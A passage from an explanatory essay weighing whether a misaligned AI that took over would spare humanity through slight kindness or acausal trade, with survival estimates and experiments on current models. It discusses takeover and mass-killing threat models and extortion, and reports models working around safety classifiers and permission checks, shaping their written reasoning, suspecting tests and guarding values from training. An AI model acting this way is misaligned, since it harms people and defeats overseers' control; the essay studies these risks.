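Greenblatt doubts that the AI would be so ignorant. He finds it quite plausible that AIs could trade acausally before their industry threatened anyone's life. He thinks the AIs in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional takeover scenario, could probably have traded this way long before they killed people. Early trade protects people less if killing them is the best way to take over.

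He also asked about buyers who don't want the AI to do anything to people that they consider as bad as death. This is a much more ordinary preference than wanting solar systems left intact. If the AI scans people against their will and lets their bodies die, it can't undo this later, however well it rebuilds the Earth. Storing scans therefore rules out a trade with these buyers, though it keeps other options open.

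Greenblatt also replied that keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources. He had once guessed that it would take at most a thousand times as much as making uploads. The commenter found this hard to believe, because supporting generation after generation of people seemed far more demanding than storing data. Greenblatt answered that the long-term upkeep matters little compared with the delay at the start, and the commenter accepted this.

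If an AI has already lost 25 billion stars by waiting a month, giving people one more star to live on would add almost nothing to its loss. But if it could scan everyone in two days and needed the full month only to shelter them, it would lose 23 billion of those stars by keeping people in their bodies, and the altruists would have to compensate it for that loss.

An AI that can scan people without killing them doesn't have to choose between the two. The table compares its options when it doesn't know which kind of buyer it will meet. The altruist's prices, in planets, are the ones Matolcsi suggested in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. The other prices are invented.

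| What the AI keeps | Altruist pays | Collector pays | Zookeeper pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans only | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Living people only | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Living people and scans | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The collector pays less for living people without scans because they will have changed by the time of the sale, whereas a zookeeper could start a zoo from either living people or scans. At these prices, an AI that is unsure about the buyers has a reason to keep people alive as well as scan them, as long as it loses little by doing both. The buyers could still disagree about the scans. An altruist who hated the idea of people waking up in a zoo might pay the AI less if it sold their scans to a zookeeper, or might pay it not to sell them.

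### Trees and dogs

Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people would consider nearly as bad as being killed. He expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from agents who want to satisfy humans' preferences in a way humans would recognise.

The commenter replied that aliens could care about so many different things that their wishes are unlikely to match those of people now living. Respect for others' boundaries might be more common than most values, because very different minds could arrive at it independently, but there are many ways to put it into practice. The commenter suspected that aliens would respect human choices more the way people respect a tree's than the way they respect a dog's. Someone who wishes a tree well decides what is good for it without asking. Another reader thought such aliens might be wiser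 and kinder to humans than humans currently are to trees.

One reader disagreed with Greenblatt's view that humans would spare aliens who wanted to go on living. The reader expected people to care about the aliens' preferences but put their own first, and perhaps to upload the aliens regardless of their wishes, because the same matter could then support vastly more minds.

Another reader imagined a planet of conscious creatures whose conventional morality says that the best possible future is one in which they build a superintelligence that turns everything, including them and their children, into paperclips. The creatures would strongly object to being stopped, but the reader predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention.

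This is a good example of the limits of respect, but the people who intervened would be overruling a wish to die. Moral disapproval would be more likely to lead a similar buyer to restrict humans' freedom than to have them killed. If it found some human custom intolerable, it might pay the AI to stop the custom and keep the people alive.

The commenter also suspected that Greenblatt's hopes for the buyers and for the AI's own care both came from how natural he thinks kindness is. Greenblatt agreed that they were linked. He would count it as evidence against both if he came to think that humans, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans.

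### Many gods

The commenter compared the AI's position to Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should try to believe, because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs whatever they might lose. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan notes that one of the earliest replies came from Denis Diderot, who said that an imam could reason just as well in this way. If one god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, Pascal's reasoning supports both religions. If a third might save only sceptics, it supports disbelief too.

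The same objection would apply to an AI that spared people merely because somebody might reward it for doing so, since somebody else might reward it for the opposite. The AI has to compare the offers to know what it should do.

But rival gods are a problem for the wager only if their demands conflict. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek points out that if some common core of belief were enough for salvation, people wouldn't need to get the details right. Altruists, collectors and zookeepers share something like a common core, since they all need the AI to preserve people's minds. So the many-gods comparison gives little reason to think a trading AI would destroy humanity without a trace, but more reason to doubt that it would leave people free.

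Some of Pascal's defenders similarly fall back on a weaker claim, that the wager at least supports belief in some god or other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* gives the standard counterexample, a god who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The equivalent for an AI would be a buyer who rewarded it for erasing every trace of humanity.

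Such a buyer matters much less than the sceptics' god, because Pascal's reward is infinite and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. A barely conceivable god therefore counts as much as a plausible one. Duncan thinks this is absurd. He imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and a choice between a lottery ticket that wins on black and one that wins on white. The first ticket is clearly better, whether the prize is a million dollars or infinite happiness. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, also consider the many-gods objection a formal problem for the wager rather than a substantive one.

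The offers for humanity in these debates are finite, so the AI can weigh each one by its probability. If there is a one in ten chance that an altruist will offer something to keep people alive, and a one in a million chance that someone else will offer the same amount to have them erased, the altruist's offer is worth 100,000 times as much.

Duncan then defends a more modest version of the objection. Once we account for probabilities, the wager favours Christianity over disbelief only if a god who saves only Christians is more likely than a god who saves only sceptics. Because salvation is so valuable, even the slightest difference in probability would decide the matter. Duncan considers both gods extremely unlikely and doubts that anyone can tell which is more likely.

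An AI comparing finite offers doesn't need such precision, because if two offers look about equally good, it loses little by taking the wrong one. But people trying to predict its choice are in much the same position as Duncan's wagerer, because a small difference between two offers they can't observe could decide whether they live. They know something about one kind of buyer, since humans such as Matolcsi have said what they would trade for and why, but nobody has published a similar account of what the collectors would offer.

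### Whether a copy counts

In his reply to Greenblatt, Soares asked whether someone has survived if copies of them go to several buyers, if they don't wake up until billions of years later, in an alien zoo, or if the aliens distort their mind before restoring it.

How much this matters depends on what a person expects the AI to do. Suppose Dora thinks there is a 30% chance that it will keep people alive in their bodies, a 50% chance that it will let them die and later run their scans, and a 20% chance that it will preserve nothing. Her chance of survival is 80% if she counts a later upload as herself and 30% if she doesn't. Emil expects altruists to win and gives the same three outcomes 70%, 10% and 20%. His chance of survival is 80% if he counts the upload as himself and 70% if he doesn't.

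Greenblatt is more like Emil. He says his numbers change little if uploads without informed consent are counted as deaths. He thinks an agent that cares about people would naturally avoid uploading those who consider it death, unless it had no better option. The commenter expects people to be scanned, and so has more reason to worry about how much a scan is worth to the person scanned.

Consent doesn't settle the matter either. The commenter imagined an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, life in their own bodies at some modest standard, and life as an upload at a thousand times that standard. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but thought this would be ambiguous consent at best. They guessed that most people, given their present beliefs, would consider uploading closer to death than to survival, but that most fully informed people would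 not. The commenter suggested an online survey, but wasn't sure it would matter much.

Some people might not want to be rescued this way. Another reader pointed out that many religious people expect their souls to live on, and would prefer an ordinary death, especially a painless one, to aliens buying their uploaded minds for a zoo. Matolcsi would pay for uploads only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the virtual people had experiences like those of physical people.

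### Paying for harm

An agent that would give up resources to keep people safe might also do so to stop someone from hurting them. An AI could therefore threaten to harm the humans in its power unless a distant altruist gave it something, or another agent could offer the AI something in return for carrying out that agent's threat. Greenblatt expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

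He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because he can't see why anyone would otherwise care about killing or tormenting this particular powerless group. He gives about an 8% chance that AIs will cause many deaths because they actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and a 4% chance that they will cause extinction for this reason. These figures also include motives an AI might pick up in training, so extortion accounts for only part of them.

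A threat is also worth making only if the target might give in. Altruists who follow logical decision theory would refuse, for the reason Soares gave when he considered threats against an AI, and the extortionist would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. This protects people only to the extent that altruists would actually refuse and extortionists know it.

The altruists would also have to tell a threat from an ordinary sale. An AI that was going to boil the oceans anyway is making a sale if it accepts payment to wait a month, whereas an AI that harms people only because someone might pay it to stop is committing extortion. The extortionist has every reason to pretend that it would have done the harm anyway. Altruists could limit the damage by never offering much more than the AI would actually lose by sparing people, since an extortionist would then gain little by pretending. But scans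 would remain a danger for as long as the AI kept them for sale, because a future extortionist could buy them too.

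## What do present AI systems show about either reason?

Researchers can't experiment on an AI that has taken over, but they can ask existing models what they value, observe how they play games against copies of themselves, and see how further training changes them. These experiments can show which motives training tends to produce and how easily those motives shift. But developers trained most of these models to behave well, and none of them has any power over humanity's survival. Tests may also have missed something about the AI that does take over.

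### How models trade off lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property", then repeatedly showed each model two of them and made it choose one. They gave each outcome a score so that the scores predicted how often the model would prefer one outcome to another. The larger the model, the better a single set of scores fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

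"Utility Engineering" used the scores to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

These preferences are ugly, but they give Christiano's argument some support. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AIs will be a million times less kind than humans, and a tenfold bias is tiny by comparison. GPT-4o also placed some positive value on the lives of everyone it was biased against. But the experiment didn't test how it would weigh those lives against a quarter of a galaxy, which is the choice an AI would face after a takeover.

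Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value a model placed on a number of lives often followed a logarithmic curve. If an AI valued galaxies this way, each additional galaxy would add less value, so it would lose little by leaving some resources for people. The curve is less comforting when it describes the value of people themselves. If it held all the way up to the world's population, losing four billion people out of eight billion would matter no more than losing one person out of two. Going from one survivor to 8,000 would add 39% as much value as going from one to eight billion. This extrapolates the curve a very long way, but an AI with such values might be content to keep only a small population of humans.

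A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what it does. To check, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. So the scores predict more than answers of A or B, but the test still covered only what models say about imagined situations.

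Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models generally gave lower scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by physical force. A few capable models didn't share this dislike, and they matter more than the average because an AI that takes over is more likely to resemble them. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. An AI that cares a little about people might therefore try to keep that care, but an AI with a harmful goal would have the same reason to keep its goal. The researchers don't claim that present models actively resist changes to their values.

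They also found that models' values became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suggest that overlapping training text is the cause. This fits Pope's view that AI systems differ mainly because of the data they learn from. It also means that the 23 models provide much less evidence about what AIs will value than 23 independent models would.

### Lessons that spread

Further training can easily change a model's apparent attitude to people. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also led it to give misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The model could still refuse directly harmful requests, so this was different from a user talking a model out of its safety rules.

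*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports caused emergent misalignment. It appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Researchers could even cause it by training a single rank-1 adapter, an add-on that changes one table of the network's weights by the product of two lists of numbers.

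Christiano's argument leaves aside AIs that want people gone, but emergent misalignment is a reason to take such AIs more seriously. If narrow training can turn a model against people in general, a misaligned AI may be hostile rather than indifferent. The same experiments suggest that a model's motives are connected, so that training one changes others. The effects of training a model to be kind might spread too, which would make it easier for an AI to acquire some care that nobody specifically taught it.

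Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that after narrow training, some questions brought out much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before that training. They also saw signs that a model's alignment scores before and after training were positively correlated. This hints that earlier dispositions leave some mark, which they must do if a trace of care is to survive later training, as Christiano hopes. But the correlation was weak evidence even for these models, and Zhang and colleagues measured how badly a model answered each question, not whether it still cared about anyone.

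### What developers now aim for

In 2023, Christiano expected developers to reward AIs for appearing kind. Anthropic now says it wants its AI to actually be kind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with the practical wisdom to apply them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training, both to create synthetic data and to rank responses. If training narrowly misses this target, it could leave an AI with the wrong priorities but some care for people. We can't infer from the stated aim how large a miss to expect.

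According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), the constitution also requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. An AI that had taken over would already have broken the ban on disempowering humanity. It might have done so reluctantly, for the sake of some other goal, and still be unwilling to kill, or it might never have cared about the rule.

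OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their documents as provisional. OpenAI writes for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the targets developers set today will still strongly influence much more powerful models. If so, tests of current models are better evidence about future ones than the gap in ability suggests. However, a takeover would be a sign that something important hadn't carried over.

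Developers' own tests suggest that this training works fairly well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that the model adheres well to the constitution and generally endorses it, with reservations about the part on accepting human correction.

The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are more mixed. While monitoring use inside the company, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The behavior wasn't hostile to people, but in Soares's scenario people die even though the AI isn't hostile to them.

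### Models that suspect a test

A model's professed care is weak evidence if the model has learned to profess it. Mythos 5.1 raises this problem in interviews about its circumstances, where its most frequent concern is that it may answer positively only because Anthropic trained it to. Anthropic also found it unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its motives.

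Models also reason about who is grading them. OpenAI researchers studied a model near the end of training meant to improve its abilities. In some scenarios, it speculated so elaborately about the purpose of the exercise that they couldn't easily tell whether it thought it was being tested. Even a model that recognises a test can misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that they will reward it for following dangerous instructions. Good behaviour in such tests might come from care for people or from a wish for high marks, and these motives could lead to very different behaviour when nobody is grading the model.

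This habit does make one part of Matolcsi's simulation plan more plausible. The plan depends on an AI acting differently because somebody may be watching and rewarding it, and some present models already reason this way. But they suspect that a developer is testing them, which is a much more ordinary possibility than humans in another branch running a simulated Earth.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing about consequences from giving them weight. A model may be able to explain exactly what harm an action would do, yet hardly consider that harm after a long struggle to get past an obstacle. The essay treats recent incidents as some evidence that this happens. An AI could likewise give perfect answers about the value of human life and still boil the oceans during a huge industrial project.

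The essay also mentions evidence that models sometimes consider how their present behaviour will affect later checkpoints, the saved versions of a model that training produces. Some models describe these as future versions of themselves. An AI that reasoned like this might protect its values from training. That would make its values more likely to last until a takeover, but no more likely to include care for humans.

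### Which box models take

Newcomb's problem is a simple test of whether an AI might be willing to trade acausally. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues reported that models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better and scored higher on general tests. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal follow-up in early 2026 with seven models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. The six that would answer the smoking lesion question also chose to smoke, so their answers fit functional decision theory.

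The follow-up then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and calculated that one box would be worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010. Grok got the same figures but still took one box. The essay suggests that Grok was reasoning from principle, but functional decision theory also recommends taking both boxes at 99% accuracy, because one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok may have been repeating a famous answer. An AI offered a share of another universe in return for a month's delay would have to calculate whether the trade was worthwhile and act on the result, so DeepSeek's switch is more encouraging than Grok's consistency. The test used only a few prompts per model and asked for "personal" answers, which may have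 influenced the results.

A team at Redwood Research built a more systematic test, DTBench, with 537 multiple-choice questions written mostly by Oesterheld. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them have correct answers and measure understanding, while the other 130 measure which choices and theories a model favours. Anthropic included a test of this kind in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more in their answers.

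People disagree about what this trend means. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thinks the models are moving towards some other theory that the questions can't detect. He cites Opus 4.7's statement that it doesn't endorse evidential decision theory. People who worked on the benchmark replied in the post's comments that evidential and functional decision theory agree on almost all of its questions, so the trend fits either. One of them examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully favour the evidential answer. The two theories agree on 13 of these, so there the model was departing from both.

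For human survival, the difference between these two theories matters less than whether an AI is updateless, and so willing to trade with survivors who might have existed but don't. The benchmark has only a few questions about updatelessness, such as counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, though its makers tentatively plan to add more. The results so far therefore make trade with survivors in real branches more plausible, but provide very little evidence about trade with merely possible survivors. They also weaken Matolcsi's guess that the first AI to take over has a decent chance of being a causal reasoner.

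Anthropic has another reason to measure these attitudes. Models that favour evidential reasoning might cooperate better with each other without communicating, which could make some risks worse. For example, a disposition that would lead an AI to spare people as part of an acausal trade might also help its copies coordinate a takeover.

### Playing against a similar model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on this kind of reasoning. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They sampled each decision ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

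| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of games at 80% similarity, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Chooses almost at random, and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

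The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. It mostly gave the model's own benefit as the goal, seldom mentioned the total benefit to both players, and appealed to superrationality more often as the similarity score rose. This supports the idea that an AI could cooperate acausally with a partner it doesn't care about.

But the models treated partners as suitable on little evidence. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when Kundu and colleagues told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that measured only random noise. Soares expects a superintelligence to check whether its partner's conduct really depends on its own. These models didn't check, so the experiment doesn't weaken his objection to acausal trade.

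The models were also much worse at cooperating when there were more than two players. In Kundu and colleagues' mathematical account, adding players makes a good outcome harder to guarantee because everyone has to change strategy together. If ten other players each have an independent 90% chance of following a player's change of strategy, the chance that all ten will follow is only 35%. Evidential cooperation across a large universe would involve far more than ten agents, though it could be worthwhile even if many of them didn't take part.

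### Training a model to defect

A model's willingness to cooperate with its copies depends on how developers train it. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against itself. Cooperating meant giving up one point so that the copy would gain two. The experimenters sampled 16 attempts at each prompt, scored each attempt by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

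If 12 of 16 attempts cooperate and four defect, the cooperators average about 0.47 points, the defectors 1.6 and the whole group 0.75. Training therefore makes defection more likely until every attempt defects and scores nothing, even though each would have scored a point if all had cooperated.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 DTBench questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. Kimi called cooperating with a twin irrational in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But it still answered no every time the experimenters asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

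For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their preferred theory in all 100 samples. These unanimous answers may not reflect firm convictions, since the Kimi experiment shows that a model's stated view can shift after brief training and depend on the wording of the question. Training may also change an AI's decision theory more easily than any slight care it has for people. Christiano expects such care to survive because it would almost never affect an AI's score, whereas the choice of decision theory affected the score in every game of the Kimi experiment.

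The experimenters designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and think it very unlikely that developers would train a released model on games so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with many AIs could push models in the same direction, more weakly but for much longer. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large this effect would be, and say that developers might easily override it by training for the decision theory they want.

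## How likely are people to survive, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability that people would survive a takeover, which none of these experiments provides. Their estimates have to account for more than care and trade, because an AI with some reason to spare people could still end up killing them.

### Killing to win

Caring slightly about humans does little to stop an AI from killing people to gain power. Suppose an AI with linear returns to resources has a 90% chance of taking over, and killing a billion people would raise that chance to 91%. The extra percentage point is worth a hundredth of all the resources it would control after a takeover. An AI that would give up only a billionth of those resources to keep these people alive would gain ten million times that much by killing them.

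In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a weak AI to kill a larger share of people than a strong one, because it would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing them. An AI with only partial control might kill most people to keep it, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many. But an AI that needed human allies might spare people for a while. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats.

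One commenter on Greenblatt's notes considered this by far the most plausible route to extinction. The commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and people building a rival AI. Once it had enough robots to manage without humans, it could release an engineered virus, which would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that killing people early could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could build up control gradually. In the *AI 2027* scenario, killing people at the end hardly improved the AIs' prospects. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

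Another reader worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking or faking human commanders' messages, then rebuild with a few robots and factories. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill under a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that their information was out of date. The reader also pointed out that competing AIs would each have a reason to strike before the others, even if the plan was risky.

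Greenblatt agrees that mass deaths become more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations. If each of ten AIs has an independent 5% chance of being in a position where mass killing helps it, there is a 40% chance that at least one is.

### Are coups a fair guide?

Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, an AI takeover itself would kill about a quarter of them on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. His estimates aren't higher partly because human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, and the plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed.

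Several readers rejected the comparison, arguing that coup leaders want a population to rule and an AI doesn't. Greenblatt answered that rulers need very few citizens where most wealth comes from minerals. One reader replied that even those rulers need foreign customers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre, whereas an AI taking over the whole world has no customers to lose. Greenblatt had already granted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a general, but he still thought the history of coups was relevant.

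The comparison with coups fits best while an AI depends on people to run its power stations and factories, because it then has the same reasons as a general to leave them at work. The comparison fits badly once robots can do those jobs. By then the AI may be too strong to fear anyone, but if it stops needing people while it still fears them, the history of coups gives little reason to think it would spare them.

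### A motive that is too weak or too late

After a takeover, even mild impatience could outweigh slight care for people. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. An AI that values everything 1% less for each year of delay would lose about 0.08% by postponing all its plans for a month, which is 800 times Greenblatt's threshold. It would wait only if it cared about people at a level of nearly one part in a thousand. Impatience also gives an AI less reason to take over, but at a 1% discount rate, spending ten years on a takeover would lose only about a tenth of the value. Such an AI could therefore still want power but be unwilling to accept the delay needed to shelter people.

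AIs that race each other could kill people for similar reasons, and an AI might also never act on such a small priority. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction, followed by weak AIs that kill people during the takeover, and then AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival. He considers complete indifference, the case Soares wrote about, a less likely cause than any of these. Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believes.

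An AI could also actively want to harm or alter people. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might acquire preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt expects, though, that an AI that reflected on its values would end up caring about something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. Christiano gives the example of an AI wanting to turn Earth into a giant datacentre. He thinks training would select for spite far less than human evolution did, because an AI gains nothing from spite during training. A reader suggested that developers might create spite anyway by training AIs to compete against each other or by trying to teach them a sense of justice.

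Trade may also come too late to save people. Weak AIs are the most likely to kill people in order to win, and they are also the least able to predict what a distant civilisation would reward them for.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt published the most detailed estimate in September 2025. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have taken over.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from care or trade, and about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a 68% chance of survival, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. A motive that strong would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the chance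 of survival to 72%. The AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The other causes add several points to the chance of extinction.

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| The takeover itself (5% of the remaining 85%) | about 4% |
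| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% |
| Total | about 23% |

Greenblatt puts the total chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die on average. His separate figures for those cases give roughly the same number. They imply that expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover kills about 21% of those who are left, and hostile AIs kill a few percent more. The expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity, with 25% from extinction and 26% (75% × 35%) from the other cases. This is an average over very different outcomes, including many in which almost everyone lives.

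He later became less optimistic. In a comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity at 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. If the second figure also covers only industrial expansion, adding the other causes would bring his total chance of extinction to nearly a third.

### Two reasons with one cause

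In the same comment, Greenblatt estimated care and trade separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive, though elsewhere in the discussion he had put the chance of slight kindness above 50%. If the AI had no rivals, a ten-billionth of its resources would cover a delay of more than six months. His 75% estimate for trade assumes that the AIs care about it and that nobody offers more for some other outcome.

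If the conditions hold and the two motives are independent, an AI lacks both in 65% × 25% of cases, or 16%. The chance that it has at least one is 84%, close to the 85% that Greenblatt used in September. But if the AI cares about people only in cases where trade would have saved them anyway, care adds nothing and the chance is 75%. The table also shows the chance if the conditions for trade are less certain.

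| Chance that the conditions for trade hold | At least one motive, if independent | At least one motive, if they overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 59% | 38% |
| 20% | 45% | 35% |

The two motives probably overlap, since Greenblatt accepts that both depend on how natural kindness is. Suppose there is an even chance that kindness comes naturally to many kinds of minds. If it does, 60% of AIs care enough and trade gives 95% an incentive. If it doesn't, the figures are 10% and 55%. These average out to Greenblatt's 35% and 75%. At least one motive is present in 98% of cases if kindness is natural and in about 60% if it isn't, for an average of 79%. That is only a little below the 84% for independent motives, but the chance of having neither motive is 20 times as high if kindness isn't natural as it is if kindness is natural.

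The conditions on trade make a bigger difference to the chance of survival. If the chance of a sufficient motive were 60% instead of 85%, and Greenblatt's 15% chance of failure stayed the same, that motive would protect people from industrial expansion in 51% of takeovers instead of 72%.

### Other people's estimates

Other estimates of the death toll vary widely. The highest in the table comes from John Clark Levin's 2026 response to Greenblatt.

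| Estimate, given a takeover | How many people die | Chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die | No figure |
| Greenblatt, before 2025 | A 50% chance that over 99% die | 33% that everyone dies |
| Greenblatt, first revision | A 40% chance that over half die | 20% that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, September 2025 | Half of humanity on average | 25% that everyone dies |
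| Levin, 2026 | 89% of humanity on average | 78% that all die, or all but a few in captivity |

Christiano also estimated in 2023 a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one within ten years of powerful AI being built. That again implies that about half of takeovers would kill most people, or slightly more if some of the deaths come later.

Levin gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or survive only as a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AI takes over, he expects 89% of people to die on average. That figure fits his other estimates if all takeovers fall within the first two outcomes and the second kills half of people on average. But a takeover could also leave nearly everyone alive. If a tenth of the cases in the third outcome were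 takeovers that killed no one, the expected death toll from a takeover would fall to about 76%. Much of Levin's disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore come from how they count takeovers.

Levin mainly argues that there are few ways to kill about half of humanity. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the accidents with any deaths kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles kills some passengers and spares others. He also expects people to fight back if an AI's industry is about to boil the oceans. Either they would stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids can limit deaths for a while, but once these systems collapse, deaths rise sharply.

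This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill half of humanity while fighting for control, but a weaker reason to expect extinction after a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, since people would already have lost nearly all their power to resist. An AI could also shelter some people and run out of time to shelter the rest. Levin adds that today's misbehaving models often seem confused or malicious rather than coldly rational, so a rogue AI might kill everyone even if that harmed its interests.

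Two commenters gave much lower odds that an AI would have a reason to spare humanity. One thought kindness was at most about 25% likely to save people, and personally put it much lower. The same commenter wouldn't put trade above 50%, and said only doubts about their own reasoning kept them from going below 1%. Their main reason for doubting trade was that so many buyers could want so many different things.

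The other commenter gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive. They put about 1% on preferences from training, 1% on trade with human survivors in other branches, and 5–10% on dealings with aliens. They argued that giving an AI real care for humans would require developers to get so much right that there probably wouldn't be a takeover. If an AI that took over still had some concern for humans, crude simulated people who praised it all day would probably satisfy that concern. For dealings with aliens to give an AI a reason to spare people, in their view, the aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for.

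The argument about developers is strong if care has to be deliberate, but Christiano is relying on a trace of care that nobody intended. The commenter's example also shows how hard it is to judge what slight care would achieve. They imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses, and expected it to slow its expansion to save people. This AI would lose eight billion units by killing everyone, as much as it would gain from eight million stars. It would accept a delay of up to about 14 minutes to avoid that loss, based on Ord's figures for what is lost through delay.

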